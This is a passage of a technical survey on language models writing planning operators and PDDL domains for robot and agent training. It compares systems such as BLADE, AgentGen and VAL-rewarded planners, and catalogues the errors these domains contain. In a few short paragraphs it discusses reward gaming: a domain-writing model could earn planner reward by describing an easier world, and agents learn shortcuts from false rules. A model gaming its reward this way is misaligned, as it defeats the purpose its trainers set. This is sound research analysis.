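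Testing an operator checks its preconditions only indirectly. An unnecessary precondition never makes an operator fail, but it stops the planner from using the operator in situations where it would work. Ada's Minecraft library has two operators for gathering beetroot with identical effects, but only one requires the agent to be holding a tool. Both passed, so the tool is evidently unnecessary.

An operator with a missing precondition can also pass if the low-level search makes up for it. `CoolObject_0` doesn't mention whether the fridge is open, so the search has to handle the door. Wong and colleagues see this as an advantage because the operators end up as detailed as the controller needs. But the score then depends on both the operator and the controller. An accurate operator may fail because the search tried only 50 possibilities, and trying 1,000 may be enough for a vague one to pass.

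### BLADE: operators for demonstrated behaviours

Ada tests by trial whether a proposed action is possible. BLADE, the system in *Learning Compositional Behaviors from Demonstration and Language* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2025), starts from recordings of actions that a person has already performed by steering a robot. Each part of a recording has a short description, such as "place the kettle on the stove". The language model infers when each behaviour is possible and what it changes.

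BLADE first cuts each recording into simple units of contact, such as grasping, pushing or placing an object, based mainly on when the gripper opens and closes. For each behaviour, the language model receives these units, a description of the behaviour, the behaviours that came before or after it in the recordings, and a list of predicate names written by people. It returns an operator with preconditions and effects, and the behaviour's sequence of contact units.

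The system then checks the operators against the recordings. It goes through the behaviours in the order they happened, tracks their effects, and counts an error when a precondition contradicts an earlier effect. For example, a person might close a drawer, open it again and put a block inside. If the language model's definition of opening a drawer omits that the drawer becomes open, the system still treats the drawer as closed when the block goes in, and counts an error. When a behaviour has too many such errors, the language model rewrites its definition.

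Unlike Ada, BLADE learns the abstraction map α, using the written operators. It assumes that just before a behaviour, the operator's preconditions are true and its effects are not yet true, and that the effects are true afterwards. Each label then holds until another behaviour changes it. This gives BLADE labelled images for every predicate, which it uses to train classifiers. It also trains a policy for each behaviour to imitate the recordings, so this stage uses no reward. To carry out a new instruction, BLADE has a language model translate it into a goal formula, makes a plan, performs the first behaviour, then replans from what the cameras show.

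The main tests used CALVIN, a simulated tabletop with coloured blocks, a drawer, a sliding door and two lights. The system learned from about six hours of recordings, then attempted three kinds of new tasks: reaching a general goal such as turning off all the lights, opening the sliding door when a block is in its way, and finding a block hidden in the drawer or behind the door.

| Method | General goals | Blocked door | Hidden block |
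|---|---|---|---|
| BLADE | 68% | 27% | 76% |
| BLADE with the simulator's true predicates | 76% | 57% | 70% |
| BLADE with labels from first and last frames only | 34% | 9% | 3% |
| Best of four other systems | 58% | 12% | 13% |

Most of the difficulty with the blocked door comes from α or from control. Replacing the classifiers with true values from the simulator more than doubled the success rate, but the robot still failed 43% of the time. The labels also matter a lot. In the third row, the classifiers were trained with an older method that used only the first and last frame of each behaviour, and the system almost never found a hidden block.

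Liu and colleagues also tested BLADE on a real robot arm in two toy kitchens, with 85 recordings for each. In each kitchen, it completed at least four of six trials for every kind of change they introduced, including a person moving the kettle during the task. In one kitchen, they replaced the trained classifiers with GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, and the success rate fell to zero. GPT-4o was more reliable at recognising whether a drawer or door was open than at judging spatial relations, such as whether the tap was lined up with the kettle.

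Because BLADE derives its labels from the operators, a mistake in an operator can spread to the abstraction map. In the published CALVIN domain, the operator for moving the sliding door to the right adds `is-slider-right` but doesn't delete `is-slider-left`. As a result, in any recording where the door moves left and then right, the labelling rule still marks the door as "left" in images that show it on the right. The check against the recordings wouldn't detect the error unless a later behaviour required the door not to be on the left. The error may have contributed to the poor results with the blocked door, although the experiments don't separate it from other causes.

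The same domain has a mistake that came from the human-written prompt. The prompt introduces a predicate called `lifted`, but its worked example uses `is-lifted`, and the language model copied both. Three operators for lifting blocks add `lifted`, while the operators for placing them require `is-lifted`. If the domain is read literally, the robot can never take a block out of the drawer and place it on the table. BLADE succeeded at that task, so some other part of the system must treat the two names as the same.

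### LLM-SOARL: operators learned from experience

The LLM-SOARL system in *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* learns its operators from the observed effects of the agent's actions instead of having the language model write them. The learning method comes from an earlier system called SORL.

In a small grid-world office, for example, people define four predicates: having coffee, having mail, having delivered coffee and having delivered mail. The agent moves at random until one of them changes. A change from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 0) means that the agent had coffee and has now delivered it. The system stores this change as an operator and trains an option to reproduce it, with an extra reward whenever the option succeeds. A planner combines the operators into plans, each time looking for a plan that earns more reward than the last.

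As long as α is accurate, an operator learned this way can't contain an effect that never happens. It also includes the delete effects that Ada's operators for heating and cooling lack. In the coffee example, the system records that the robot no longer has the coffee. But the system can't tell from a single observation which facts in the starting state were necessary. In the first room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, it learned two operators for going from the right ladder to the middle one, because the character had the key in one case and not in the other.

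The language model helps undo this duplication. It gives each change a short label with a start and an end point, and it gave both of these operators the label `act(RightLadder, MiddleLadder)`. When a new operator has the same label as a stored skill, the agent can reuse the skill instead of learning it again. The agent stores only reliable skills, which in Montezuma's Revenge meant a success rate of 95%.

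In the office, the agent learned new deliveries faster than SORL did after the task changed, although the paper shows this only as curves. It isn't clear that the gain required a language model. SORL has no comparable way to reuse skills, and in the ladder example, a simple program that ignored unchanged predicates would also have found the match.

The language model also interprets constraints. It extracts the two forbidden objects from an instruction not to bump into plants or the printer. The system looks up the corresponding predicates and, whenever one of them becomes true, penalizes the agent and ends the episode. The language model's output is a specification here, because if it left out the printer, no other reward would teach the agent to avoid it.

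The penalty works only after the agent has broken the rule. In a version of Montezuma's Revenge with a forbidden stone, the violation rate rose during the first 0.7 million steps and reached zero by 1.5 million. Agents in the office broke fewer rules in total when they practised each delivery separately before attempting both together.

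## Can a language model add the operators that an existing domain lacks?

Ada began with a few basic operators and built a library around them. Many robots already have a working domain, but it may lack the operators to deal with something new in the room. Suppose a coffee robot can pick up a pod from the table and place it in the machine, but someone leaves the pod in a drawer. No operator in the domain deals with drawers, so the planner finds no plan. The robot needs a new operator so that the planner can find a plan, and a new skill to carry out that operator.

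### Finding the operator by exploration

Earlier systems let the agent act until it came across a solution. *SPOTTER* (Sarathy, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2021) puts an agent in a grid world where a ball blocks a locked door. The planning domain describes movement only as going to an object, so no sequence of its operators moves the ball out of the way. The agent explores with low-level moves until it reaches a state from which the planner can get to the goal. It then trains a policy to reach such states reliably and looks for preconditions under which that policy does well. This gives the planner a new operator that it can reuse for other goals in the same grid.

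*RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) deals with a plan that exists but fails when the agent carries it out. In its Minecraft-like grid world, the agent knows how to extract rubber from a tree, but a new kind of tree yields rubber only if the agent first places a tap beside it. When the extraction fails, a learner takes over and is rewarded for reaching a state from which the plan can continue. To shorten the search, the learner favours new actions and the failed operator, and it sometimes walks to the new object before exploring.

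Both systems depend on the agent reaching a useful state by chance. That is plausible in a small grid, but less so for a robot arm, which chooses from a continuous range of movements at every step and needs a long sequence of suitable ones to open a drawer. *Novelty Adaptation Through Hybrid Large Language Model (LLM)-Symbolic Planning* (Lu, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of *Curiosity-Driven Imagination* (Lorang, Lu and Scheutz, 2025), a system that also discovers operators by exploring. The 2026 method instead asks a language model which operator is missing.

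The comparison of the two approaches covered four simulated tasks, with ten runs of each. An exploring agent had up to a million steps to find any state from which the planner could reach the goal.

| Task | New object | Exploration | Language model | Time with language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | A lid that blocks the pot | 10/10 | 10/10 | 75 s |
| Nut assembly | A round peg that holds the nut | 0/10 | 10/10 | 121 s |
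| Coffee (box) | An open box that holds the pod | 0/10 | 10/10 | 45 s |
| Coffee (drawer) | A closed drawer that holds the pod | 0/10 | 7/10 | 682 s |

Exploration worked only in the kitchen, where the arm can knock the lid off by accident. It took 86 seconds there, about as long as the language model took. It ran for more than seven hours on each of the other tasks without success.

The comparison favours the language model in one respect, because lids, boxes and drawers are new to the robot's domain but common in the model's training text. Lu and colleagues chose everyday objects for this reason, so we can't tell from their results how well the method would work with an unfamiliar device.

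### Asking for one operator at a time

The method combines a breadth-first search from the initial state with questions to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The program gives o3 the current state, the goal, the existing operators, and the facts that are true and false of the new object. It requests one intuitive operator that the domain lacks and that the robot could carry out immediately, samples five answers, and takes the most common one.

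An ordinary symbolic search then checks whether the new operator makes the goal reachable. If it doesn't, the program applies each operator possible in the current state, including the new one, and repeats the question in each resulting state. It stops when it finds a plan or reaches a depth limit.

The drawer task needs two new operators. The model first has to propose `open-drawer`, but there is still no plan because no operator takes a pod out of a drawer. When the search reaches a state with the drawer open, the model can propose `pick-up-from-drawer`, and the existing operators complete the plan. No other task needs two new operators, which probably explains why this one took longest and had the only failures.

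The language model never has to plan ahead, since each question concerns a single action in a known state. But the symbolic check tests only whether the operator completes a plan. If the model proposed taking the pod straight out of the closed drawer, the planner would find a plan at once and the search would stop. At this stage, only the wording of the prompt and the vote among five samples protect against such an operator. Voting removes occasional mistakes but not those the model makes most of the time. Lu and colleagues observe that voting greatly reduced errors in the operators and in the order of their effects, but they give no figures.

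An impossible operator should fail later, when the robot tries to learn it. The main loop then starts the search again, but the published pseudocode doesn't pass the failure on to the language model, so the model may well propose the same operator again. *SCALAR* instead uses the results of training to revise the preconditions and effects of a proposed skill.

The loop also doesn't repair existing operators. If the original `pick-up-pod` doesn't require an open drawer, the planner finds a plan without any new operator, and the loop keeps reusing the faulty definition. Goel and colleagues address a failure closer to this one.

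Finally, Lu and colleagues assume that the existing predicates can describe the new operator. The robot must also recognise a drawer as a kind of container, so that it can apply its existing test for `open`. If the drawer had a child lock and the domain had no predicate for locks, the language model could not write the operator correctly.

### Preconditions copied from a single state

The language model names the new operator, chooses its parameters, and writes its effects in the order in which the robot should achieve them. A program fills in the preconditions by copying the facts about those parameters from the current state. It then replaces the particular objects with variables. With the facts that Lu and colleagues use as their example, `open-drawer` looks like this:

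```
(:action open-drawer
  :parameters (?d - drawer ?g - gripper)
  :precondition (and (not (open ?d))
                     (not (grasped ?d ?g)))
  :effect (and (grasped ?d ?g) (open ?d)))
```

Copying guarantees that the operator applies in the state where the search needs it. It also avoids relying on the language model to generate every condition. However, we can't tell from one state which of its facts are necessary.

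The second precondition above, `(not (grasped ?d ?g))`, is an example. It became a requirement because the gripper happened not to be holding the handle when the operator was requested during the search. A robot that has just pushed the drawer shut and still holds the handle could pull it open again, but the planner can't use `open-drawer` until the robot lets go. If the domain has an operator for letting go, the plan needs one extra step. If it doesn't, the planner may find no plan for a task that the robot could easily do.

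LLM-SOARL's duplicate operators in Montezuma's Revenge had the same cause. In Lu and colleagues' system, that cause would probably lead to another query to the language model and more training for a skill the robot nearly has.

Copying can also leave out a condition that matters. For example, a drawer might have an electric lock that opens only when a wall switch is on. The fact `(on switch1)` involves neither the drawer nor the gripper, so the program doesn't copy it. The operator works as long as the switch stays on, but the planner will keep using it after someone turns the switch off.

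Sarathy and colleagues get preconditions from the learned policy by looking for conditions under which its expected reward is high. This requires experience in many states, which Lu and colleagues want to avoid, but unlike copying from one state, it gives evidence about which conditions matter. A compromise would be to copy the preconditions first and then drop any that don't affect the trained skill's success.

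Replacing `drawer1` with a variable lets the planner use the operator for any drawer, although the robot has practised on only one. Each of the four tasks introduces a single new object, so the experiments don't test whether a skill works on a second drawer with a different handle.

### A reward for each effect in turn

When the plan reaches an operator that has no skill, the robot trains one. The operator's effects become sub-goals, in the order that the language model gave them. Let m be the number of effects, counted from the start of the list, that hold before the first one that doesn't. The reward at each step is

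10¹ + 10² + … + 10ᵐ + 10ᵐ · f,

where f is a number from −1 to 1 that measures progress towards the next effect. Effect i therefore pays 10ⁱ once the robot has reached it, and the shaping for that effect can't exceed 10ⁱ⁻¹. If every effect holds, the last term disappears.

For `open-drawer`, the first effect is that the gripper holds the handle and the second is that the drawer is open. Here is what the robot gets in several situations:

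| Situation | Handle held | Drawer open | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper approaches the handle at half its top speed | 0.5 | not counted | 0.5 |
| Gripper holds the handle, drawer doesn't move | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Gripper pulls the drawer at half its top speed | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Gripper holds the handle, drawer is open | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Drawer is open, gripper is still and holds nothing | 0 | not counted | 0 |

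In the first phase of training, the robot is rewarded only for the handle, with a maximum of 10 per step. The reward for opening the drawer becomes available once the robot has learned to grasp.

As the last row of the table shows, the robot earns nothing for the open drawer unless it keeps its grip on the handle, because the sum stops at the first unmet effect. A robot that opened the drawer by hooking a finger over its edge would get no credit, even though the pod would be just as easy to reach.

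The same rule makes a hallucinated effect especially harmful at the start of the list. Suppose the language model writes `(unlocked drawer1)` and then `(open drawer1)` for a drawer that has no lock. The simulator never marks the drawer as unlocked, so m stays at 0, the reward stays between −1 and 1, and the robot gets no extra reward for opening the drawer. The phases also block the second effect, because training can't move past a sub-goal that the robot never reaches. If the hallucinated effect came last, the robot could still learn to open the drawer, but the system would never count the skill as finished.

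The rule has no counter, so the robot receives 10 at every step while it holds the handle, for a discounted total of about 780 over 150 steps at γ = 0.99. If the episode ended at success, the robot would earn more by holding the handle and waiting than by opening the drawer for a single reward of 110. The episode therefore has to continue after success, as with the reward for position along a plan. The trained robots did open the drawer, so the episodes probably continued.

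### Choosing among reward functions

People wrote the rule for adding up the rewards, but the language model o4-mini writes the code for f. For the handle, its code divides how much closer the gripper came in the last step by the furthest it can move in one step. For the drawer, the code does the same with the distance between the handle and the cabinet.

The program requests three versions of this code and discards any that crash. It trains a separate PPO agent with each remaining version, and every 200,000 steps it drops the version whose agent reaches the sub-goal least often. The best version and its policy carry over to the next sub-goal, for which o4-mini writes three new pieces of code.

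This competition can expose bad reward code because the program scores each version by whether the robot achieves the effect, not by how much reward it collects. Comparing the agents can't reveal a bad effect, though, because all three pursue the same list. If the first effect on the list is impossible, all three score zero.

Lu and colleagues compared their method with two simpler rewards. The agent receives the first only when all the effects hold. The second adds a bonus for each effect but has no shaping. The table shows each skill's average success rate over ten runs.

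| Skill | All effects at once | Bonus per effect | Bonuses and shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift lid from pot | 0% | 58% | 99% |
| Lift nut from peg | 0% | 13% | 89% |
| Take pod from box | 14% | 7% | 100% |
| Open drawer | 10% | 0% | 99% |
| Take pod from drawer | 0% | 0% | 99% |

The full method did significantly better than both alternatives on every skill. Bonuses alone helped clearly only with the lid. With the drawer, the agent achieved 15% of the sub-goals on average and never opened it, which means it grasped the handle in about 30% of attempts. Dividing a task into sub-goals is evidently not enough when each sub-goal is hard to reach by chance.

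It is less clear how much of the gain comes from shaping and how much from training several agents and keeping the best. Lu and colleagues show that the three versions often learned at different speeds, and they argue that having several protects against a poor one. But they didn't run the whole method with a single version, so they didn't measure separately how much having several helps.

The all-at-once baseline, LEAGUE-sparse, is a weakened form of Cheng and Xu's LEAGUE. Cheng and Xu used dense rewards that came with their simulator. For grasping, the reward was 1 − tanh(10d), where d is the distance in metres from the gripper to the object, so a gripper 10 cm away earned 0.24. They also had a motion planner bring the gripper to 4 cm above its target before the learned policy took over. The first column therefore shows how hard the skills are to learn from a sparse reward, but not how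 well LEAGUE would have done.

All these skills were trained with a perfect abstraction map. The program that checks the effects reads the true state of the simulator, and it also checks that the robot hasn't changed anything else by accident. A physical robot would have to detect such side effects with its cameras. Ada's filter doesn't check for them.

The reported success rates are for finding the operators and for learning the skills, not for making coffee from start to finish. If the steps combined without further losses, an attempt at the drawer task would succeed about 69% of the time (0.7 × 0.99 × 0.99), and most failures would come from the search for operators.

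### LEAGUE and LEAGUE++

LEAGUE learns skills inside a domain that people have written. Its planner helps decide what the robot should practise next. The robot repeatedly tries to carry out a plan, and whenever a skill fails, the system saves the state in which that skill started and then trains the skill from the saved states. In a simplified version of the hammer task, the robot at first practised only opening the cabinet, because it couldn't yet reach the later steps. Once it could open the cabinet, it began to practise picking up the hammer.

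This schedule determines when to train each operator, but it can't add one that the domain lacks. Cheng and Xu list the need for a complete set of operators as a limitation, along with the need for dense rewards from the environment.

*LEAGUE++* (2024), by Cheng and Xu with Zhaoyi Li and Kelin Yu, addressed both limitations. A language model breaks the task down, creates operators and writes the dense rewards. The system also keeps a library of skills and starts training a new skill from the policy of one with a related meaning. It outperformed the baselines in four simulated domains. In *Continual Robot Learning via Language-Guided Skill Acquisition* (2026), Cheng, Li and colleagues describe what appears to be a later version, called LG-SAIL, which they tested in six simulated domains and ran on a physical robot.

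Lu and colleagues write that LEAGUE++ assumes a fully specified domain and can't recover when an operator is missing. But the LEAGUE++ paper claims automatic "operator creation", and *LEACL* (Heravi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) also describes LEAGUE++ as creating operators. Lu and colleagues may mean that LEAGUE++ writes its operators at the start and doesn't look for more when planning fails. Even so, its domain isn't fully specified in advance, because a language model writes the operators.

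They also criticize LEAGUE++ for relying on a single reward function for each skill, since a bad one can waste a lot of training. Heravi and colleagues go further and question dense rewards altogether, because such rewards may not match the real objective. In Cheng and Xu's experiments, for example, an agent received a separate reward for each stage of the hammer task. It learned to grip the hammer by its head, which kept the hammer from slipping but also prevented it from fitting into the drawer.

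LEACL keeps the reward sparse and makes the task easier at first. A language model divides the task into sub-goals in PDDL, using predicates that people supply, and then writes a program that generates variants of each sub-goal. For example, a robot learning to open a drawer might first open it a quarter of the way, then halfway, then fully. An existing curriculum algorithm chooses which variant to practise based on the agent's progress. On five simulated manipulation tasks, LEACL reached higher final success rates than training with human-designed dense rewards. However, the language model still chooses the sub-goals, so the robot can learn the wrong behaviour even if the reward code has no errors.

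## What if the generated domain is the whole training environment?

The robots and game agents described so far all learned in a simulator, a game or a real kitchen that existed apart from the domain. If the language model got an operator wrong, the drawer stayed shut or the goal check failed. Some researchers instead have a language model write both the environment and its tasks, then train another model on them.

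*PDDLGym* (2020) describes software that automatically turns a PDDL domain and problem into an environment. The agent acts in it by choosing operators, and the STRIPS rule gives the next state. There is no raw state to translate, so no abstraction map α is needed. The domain then specifies what is possible as well as what counts as success.

### How AgentGen writes its environments

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *AGENTGEN*, had GPT-4 write 592 environments in PDDL. They found that a language model produces little variety when asked for random environments, so AgentGen also gives it a passage from an "inspiration corpus" to build on. The corpus was LIMA, a varied collection of instructions. For example, a question about how to improve a diet with peanut butter powder led to an environment about a nutritionist writing a recipe book.

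GPT-4 first describes the environment in English, including the actions, their preconditions and effects, and any restrictions. It then writes a PDDL domain from this description. A program checks the syntax and returns any errors for correction. Domains that pass the check go into a library, which supplies examples for later prompts.

GPT-4 writes ten tasks for each environment, then derives ten more by simplifying the goal conditions or making them take more steps to meet. Hu and colleagues included the easier versions because many language models fail even simple planning tasks and can't learn much from difficult ones.

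Hu and colleagues then ran the planner Fast Downward on 11,840 tasks, which produced 7,246 trajectories, or sequences of observations and actions. They don't explain the gap, but some tasks probably had no solution. If so, the planner acts as a second filter after the syntax check, though it catches only some kinds of error. In the coffee domain, leaving out the operator `open-drawer` makes the task impossible, so it would drop out. Leaving the precondition `(open ?d)` out of `pick-up-pod` makes the task easier, so the faulty two-step plan would go into the training data.

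Finally, GPT-4 writes an English phrase for each predicate and operator. The model being trained therefore reads states and gives actions in English, although the underlying rules are in PDDL.

### What the trained models gained

AgentGen uses supervised training, in which the models learn to reproduce the planner's actions without any reward or trial and error. Hu and colleagues trained two sizes of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and tested them on four classic PDDL domains, such as stacking blocks and changing a tyre. They also tested them on three environments not written in PDDL: household chores, a grid world and text adventures. The progress score measures how closely the agent's state matches the goal.

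| Model | PDDL tasks solved | PDDL progress | Other tasks solved | Other progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with AgentGen | 15.0% | 33.3% | 16.0% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.7% | 79.0% | 21.8% | 43.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B with AgentGen | 58.3% | 81.5% | 25.5% | 48.8% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 61.7% | 81.2% | 44.9% | 62.9% |

The small model clearly improved. Hu and colleagues also trained it on AgentInstruct, an older dataset with trajectories from only six environments, and that version solved 1.7% of the PDDL tasks. The evidence that the large model improved on PDDL tasks is weak. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 60 tasks, and if so, the rise from 56.7% to 58.3% is one extra task. GPT-4 solved more tasks than the large model, so the claim that the large model surpassed it rests on the progress score.

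Hu and colleagues saved several versions of each model during training and kept the one that did best on the PDDL test tasks, which inflates the PDDL scores somewhat. They didn't use the other three environments to choose the version, so the gains there are better evidence that the models learned something general.

### A recipe that nobody can finish

Hu and colleagues print the domain about the nutritionist in full. It has four operators:

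| Operator | Requires | Adds | Removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| research_ingredient | nutritionist in office | research done | nothing |
| develop_recipe | research done, computer charged | recipe draft | computer charged |
| test_recipe | nutritionist in kitchen, recipe draft, ingredients | recipe tested | nothing |
| finalize_recipe | recipe tested, computer charged | nothing | recipe tested, computer charged |

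According to the English description, the computer needs charging after every three hours of use. In the PDDL, writing one draft drains the computer and no operator recharges it, so a nutritionist who develops a recipe can never finalize that recipe. No operator moves her from the office to the kitchen either. Finalizing a recipe should produce a completed recipe, but the operator only removes facts, so it is useful in a plan only if the goal requires one of those facts to be false.

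The domain is valid PDDL, and the planner can still solve some tasks in it. In the example Hu and colleagues print, the goal is that the computer is charged and that Jordan has tested a recipe for almond butter bars. The computer is already charged at the start, so the goal is met as soon as Jordan tests the recipe. But the trajectory continues with Jordan developing a recipe, which permanently drains the computer.

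A correct planner would not return this plan for the stated goal. The PDDL goal may have required the computer *not* to be charged, and the translation into English may have lost the "not". If so, the two steps were a sensible plan for the original goal, but the model in training learned to drain a computer when asked for a charged one.

### A validator's verdict as the reward

AgentGen's models imitate a planner, but a model can also write its own plans and receive a reward when they work. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) tried this with VAL, a program that checks whether a plan is valid in a given domain. They used ten domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with minor changes, so no language model wrote the rules.

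The learner was Qwen-3-1.7B, a small language model. It read a domain and a problem and wrote several plans, which VAL checked. The reward was 1 for a plan that reached the goal, 0.1 for a plan that followed the rules but missed the goal, −0.1 for a plan with an unmet precondition, and 0 for a syntax error or other failure. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each plan's reward with the average for the same problem. If three plans receive 1, 0.1 and −0.1, the average is 0.33, so the model becomes more likely to write plans like the first and less likely to write plans like the other two.

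The untrained model almost never earned a useful reward, so Belcamino and colleagues first gave it one pass of supervised training on a planner's solutions, written without step numbers or brackets to save text. The table shows how the model after reinforcement learning and a purely supervised one performed on 1,000 new problems from the familiar domains and 500 from two unfamiliar ones.

| Training | Valid plans, familiar domains | Valid plans, unfamiliar domains |
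|---|---|---|
| Supervised, three passes | 82.9% | 0% |
| Supervised, compact format, three passes | 72.2% | 0% |
| Compact format, one supervised pass and one with VAL's reward | 78.1% | 0% |
| Supervised, arbitrary names | 71.4% | 0% |

With the compact format, training on VAL's reward did better than further imitation, but the gain was uneven. The share of valid plans rose from 4% to 92% in Blocksworld but fell from 62% to 14% in Parking. Each pass also took about five times as long, because the model had to write and check several plans per problem. All figures come from single training runs.

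The model's performance depended on the meaning of the names in a domain, which VAL doesn't use. When Belcamino and colleagues replaced the names with labels like `p_3`, assigned differently for each problem, the success rate in the Maintenance domain fell from 98% to zero.

In unfamiliar domains, the failed plans mostly respected the preconditions but looped or wandered without approaching the goal. The reward of 0.1 for legal but unfinished plans can't be the main cause, since the models without this reward did the same.

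Belcamino and colleagues suggest that ten domains may be too few for a model to learn planning in general. AgentGen's gains with 592 environments fit this explanation, but its models were also much larger and received the new state after every action instead of writing the whole plan at once. We therefore can't tell from these two studies how much the number of domains matters.

### Rewards for single steps

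VAL's reward applies to a whole plan. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, use PDDL to score each step. They train process reward models, which score each step in a chain of reasoning, rather than an agent that plans. Others can then use these models to select or reward a language model's answers.

People usually label the training data for such models by hand, or a language model estimates the labels. Pisano and Navigli instead compute them with a planner that finds shortest plans. An action scores:

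- 0 if its preconditions don't hold;
- 0.25 if the goal is unreachable afterwards;
- 0.5 if the best continuation has to return to an earlier state;
- 0.75 if it is possible but not part of any shortest plan;
- 1 if it is part of a shortest plan.

They scored nearly a million steps in 11 domains, mostly from planning competitions, and translated the steps into English. Adding this data to existing training sets helped models detect errors in mathematics as well as planning. One benchmark of mathematical solutions combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions into a score out of 100. The added data raised this score from 30.4 to 44.0 for a model trained on one common dataset, but only from 73.5 to 73.6 for the strongest existing model.

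The gain was much larger in Rooms, a navigation domain that Pisano and Navigli held back from training. The strongest model's score there rose from 17.3 to 90.3. Belcamino and colleagues, by contrast, report zero for new domains. Judging whether a step is correct may transfer more easily than finding a plan, although Rooms also resembles some navigation domains in the training data.

These scores are exact with respect to the domain, so a mistake in the domain goes straight into them. Suppose the coffee robot faces a closed drawer and `pick-up-pod` lacks the precondition that the drawer is open:

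| Action | Score in the correct domain | Score in the faulty domain |
|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 1 | 0.75 |
| Take the pod from the closed drawer | 0 | 1 |

The faulty domain gives the impossible action the top score and the necessary one a lower score. Pisano and Navigli avoid most of this risk by using established domains and problems that weren't written by a language model. They suggest, as future work, automatically translating problems from English into PDDL, which would bring the risk back.

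### Reinforcement learning in generated worlds

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have used reinforcement learning to train a separate agent on PDDL domains written by a language model. AgentGen uses generated domains, but its training is supervised. Belcamino and colleagues use reinforcement learning, but on established domains.

*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) comes close to using the generated domain as the whole training environment, but the learner is the model that writes the PDDL. Qwen2.5-7B generates a domain and a problem, and the planner's results help determine its reward. If the reward depended only on whether the planner succeeds, the model could earn it by describing an easier world than the one in the original text.

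In *Reasoning Core*, Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026) generate random PDDL domains with a program instead of a language model. They provide reward functions for reinforcement learning but haven't yet reported any such training. A random domain isn't meant to describe anything real, so its preconditions can't be false the way a kitchen domain's can. The program or the English version of a problem can still contain errors, and Lacombe and colleagues warn that a small fraction of their problems may have them.

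Generated environments appeal to researchers because training in varied environments seems to help. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) trained language models by reinforcement learning in 400 hand-built environments, including sorting tasks and Sudoku. Models trained in more environments did better in environments they had not seen. Building hundreds of environments by hand takes a lot of expert work, which a language model could save.

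Outside PDDL, researchers already generate training environments as program code, which often has faults. *Agent World Model* (2026), a system for generating such environments, runs each component and returns errors to the language model for up to five rounds of correction. To save money, it accepts errors in up to 10% of cases at each stage. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), only 48.6% of the tasks in newly generated web environments were feasible. Repeated checking and repair raised this to 90.7%. Agents trained with PPO in the unrepaired environments learned poorly because many attempts failed due to faults in the environment rather than the agent's mistakes.

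One sign of an impossible task is that no agent ever completes it. *AutoEnv* (2025) uses a related sign and discards an environment if a weaker model consistently earns more reward there than a stronger one. Neither sign would reveal an error that lets a robot reach into a closed drawer, because the task is feasible and a stronger model would probably find the shortcut sooner.

The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a correct environment as one with valid state transitions, solvable tasks and reliable reward signals. These properties may be enough for a game or a puzzle, but an environment that stands in for a real kitchen must also have the same rules as that kitchen.

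### A false rule that is true in training

Suppose an agent learns to make coffee entirely inside the faulty domain, with a reward of 1 for a loaded machine and γ = 0.9. Taking the pod from the closed drawer finishes the task in two steps and earns a discounted reward of 0.9. Opening the drawer first takes three steps and earns 0.81. The agent therefore learns to leave the drawer closed, and more training reinforces this behavior.

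VAL would accept the shorter plan because the plan meets every precondition in the faulty domain and reaches the goal. VAL checks the plan only against that domain and has no information about real drawers.

Ada and the system by Lu and colleagues would each have tried the faulty operator in a simulator that did not contain the same mistake. An agent trained only in the generated domain first encounters a real drawer after training, when rewards no longer correct its behaviour.

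How much a false rule matters depends on what the training is for. If the aim is to teach a language model to track preconditions and plan ahead, a false rule may do little harm as long as the model can read the rules of each new task. AgentGen's small model improved on unrelated tasks even though at least one of its training worlds made little sense. But if the aim is to train an agent for the kitchen the domain describes, the agent will learn behavior from the false rule that fails in that kitchen.

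Hu and colleagues tested only for general skill. They did not test the trained models in a real or independently simulated version of the nutritionist's office, so their results can't show what the models learned from the errors in that domain. A direct test would train one agent on a generated domain and another on a corrected copy, then compare them in the environment both domains are meant to describe.

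## What errors do language models make in planning domains, and how often?

Language models make about a dozen kinds of mistake in PDDL. One is the missing precondition that lets the coffee robot reach into a closed drawer. Some mistakes stop a planner from reading the domain. Others leave a domain that looks right and yields plans, but whose rules differ from those of the environment it should describe.

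### The kinds of error

The table gives one example of each kind. The example of swapped parameters comes from Blocksworld, a standard test domain in which a robot arm stacks blocks, and the rest come from the coffee domain.

| Error | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | `:preconditions (and (open ?d) ...)` | The keyword is `:precondition` |
| Wrong type | `(open ?p)` | `?p` is a pod, and only drawers can be open |
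| Wrong number of arguments | `(in ?p)` | The drawer is missing |
| Missing precondition | `pick-up-pod` requires only `(in ?p ?d)` and `(hand-empty)` | The robot can take a pod from a closed drawer |
| Superfluous precondition | `place-pod` also requires `(hand-empty)` | The robot can never place the pod it is holding |
| Missing add effect | `open-drawer` has only the effect `(not (closed ?d))` | The drawer never becomes open |
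| Missing delete effect | `pick-up-pod` lacks `(not (in ?p ?d))` | The pod is in the hand and in the drawer |
| Hallucinated effect | `pick-up-pod` adds `(closed ?d)` and deletes `(open ?d)` | Real drawers don't shut when the robot takes a pod |
| Swapped parameters | Stacking `?x` on `?y` requires `(holding ?y)` and `(clear ?x)` | The arm should hold `?x`, and `?y` should be clear |
| Missing predicate | The domain has no `slot-empty` | The machine accepts any number of pods |
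| Missing operator | The domain has no `open-drawer` | No plan exists if the drawer is closed |
| Wrong goal | `(:goal (and (loaded pod1 machine1) (open drawer1)))` | The user never asked for an open drawer |

A parser catches syntax errors, wrong types and wrong numbers of arguments. It would also catch most swapped parameters in the coffee domain, because a drawer and a pod have different types. In Blocksworld both parameters are blocks, so the parser misses the swap.

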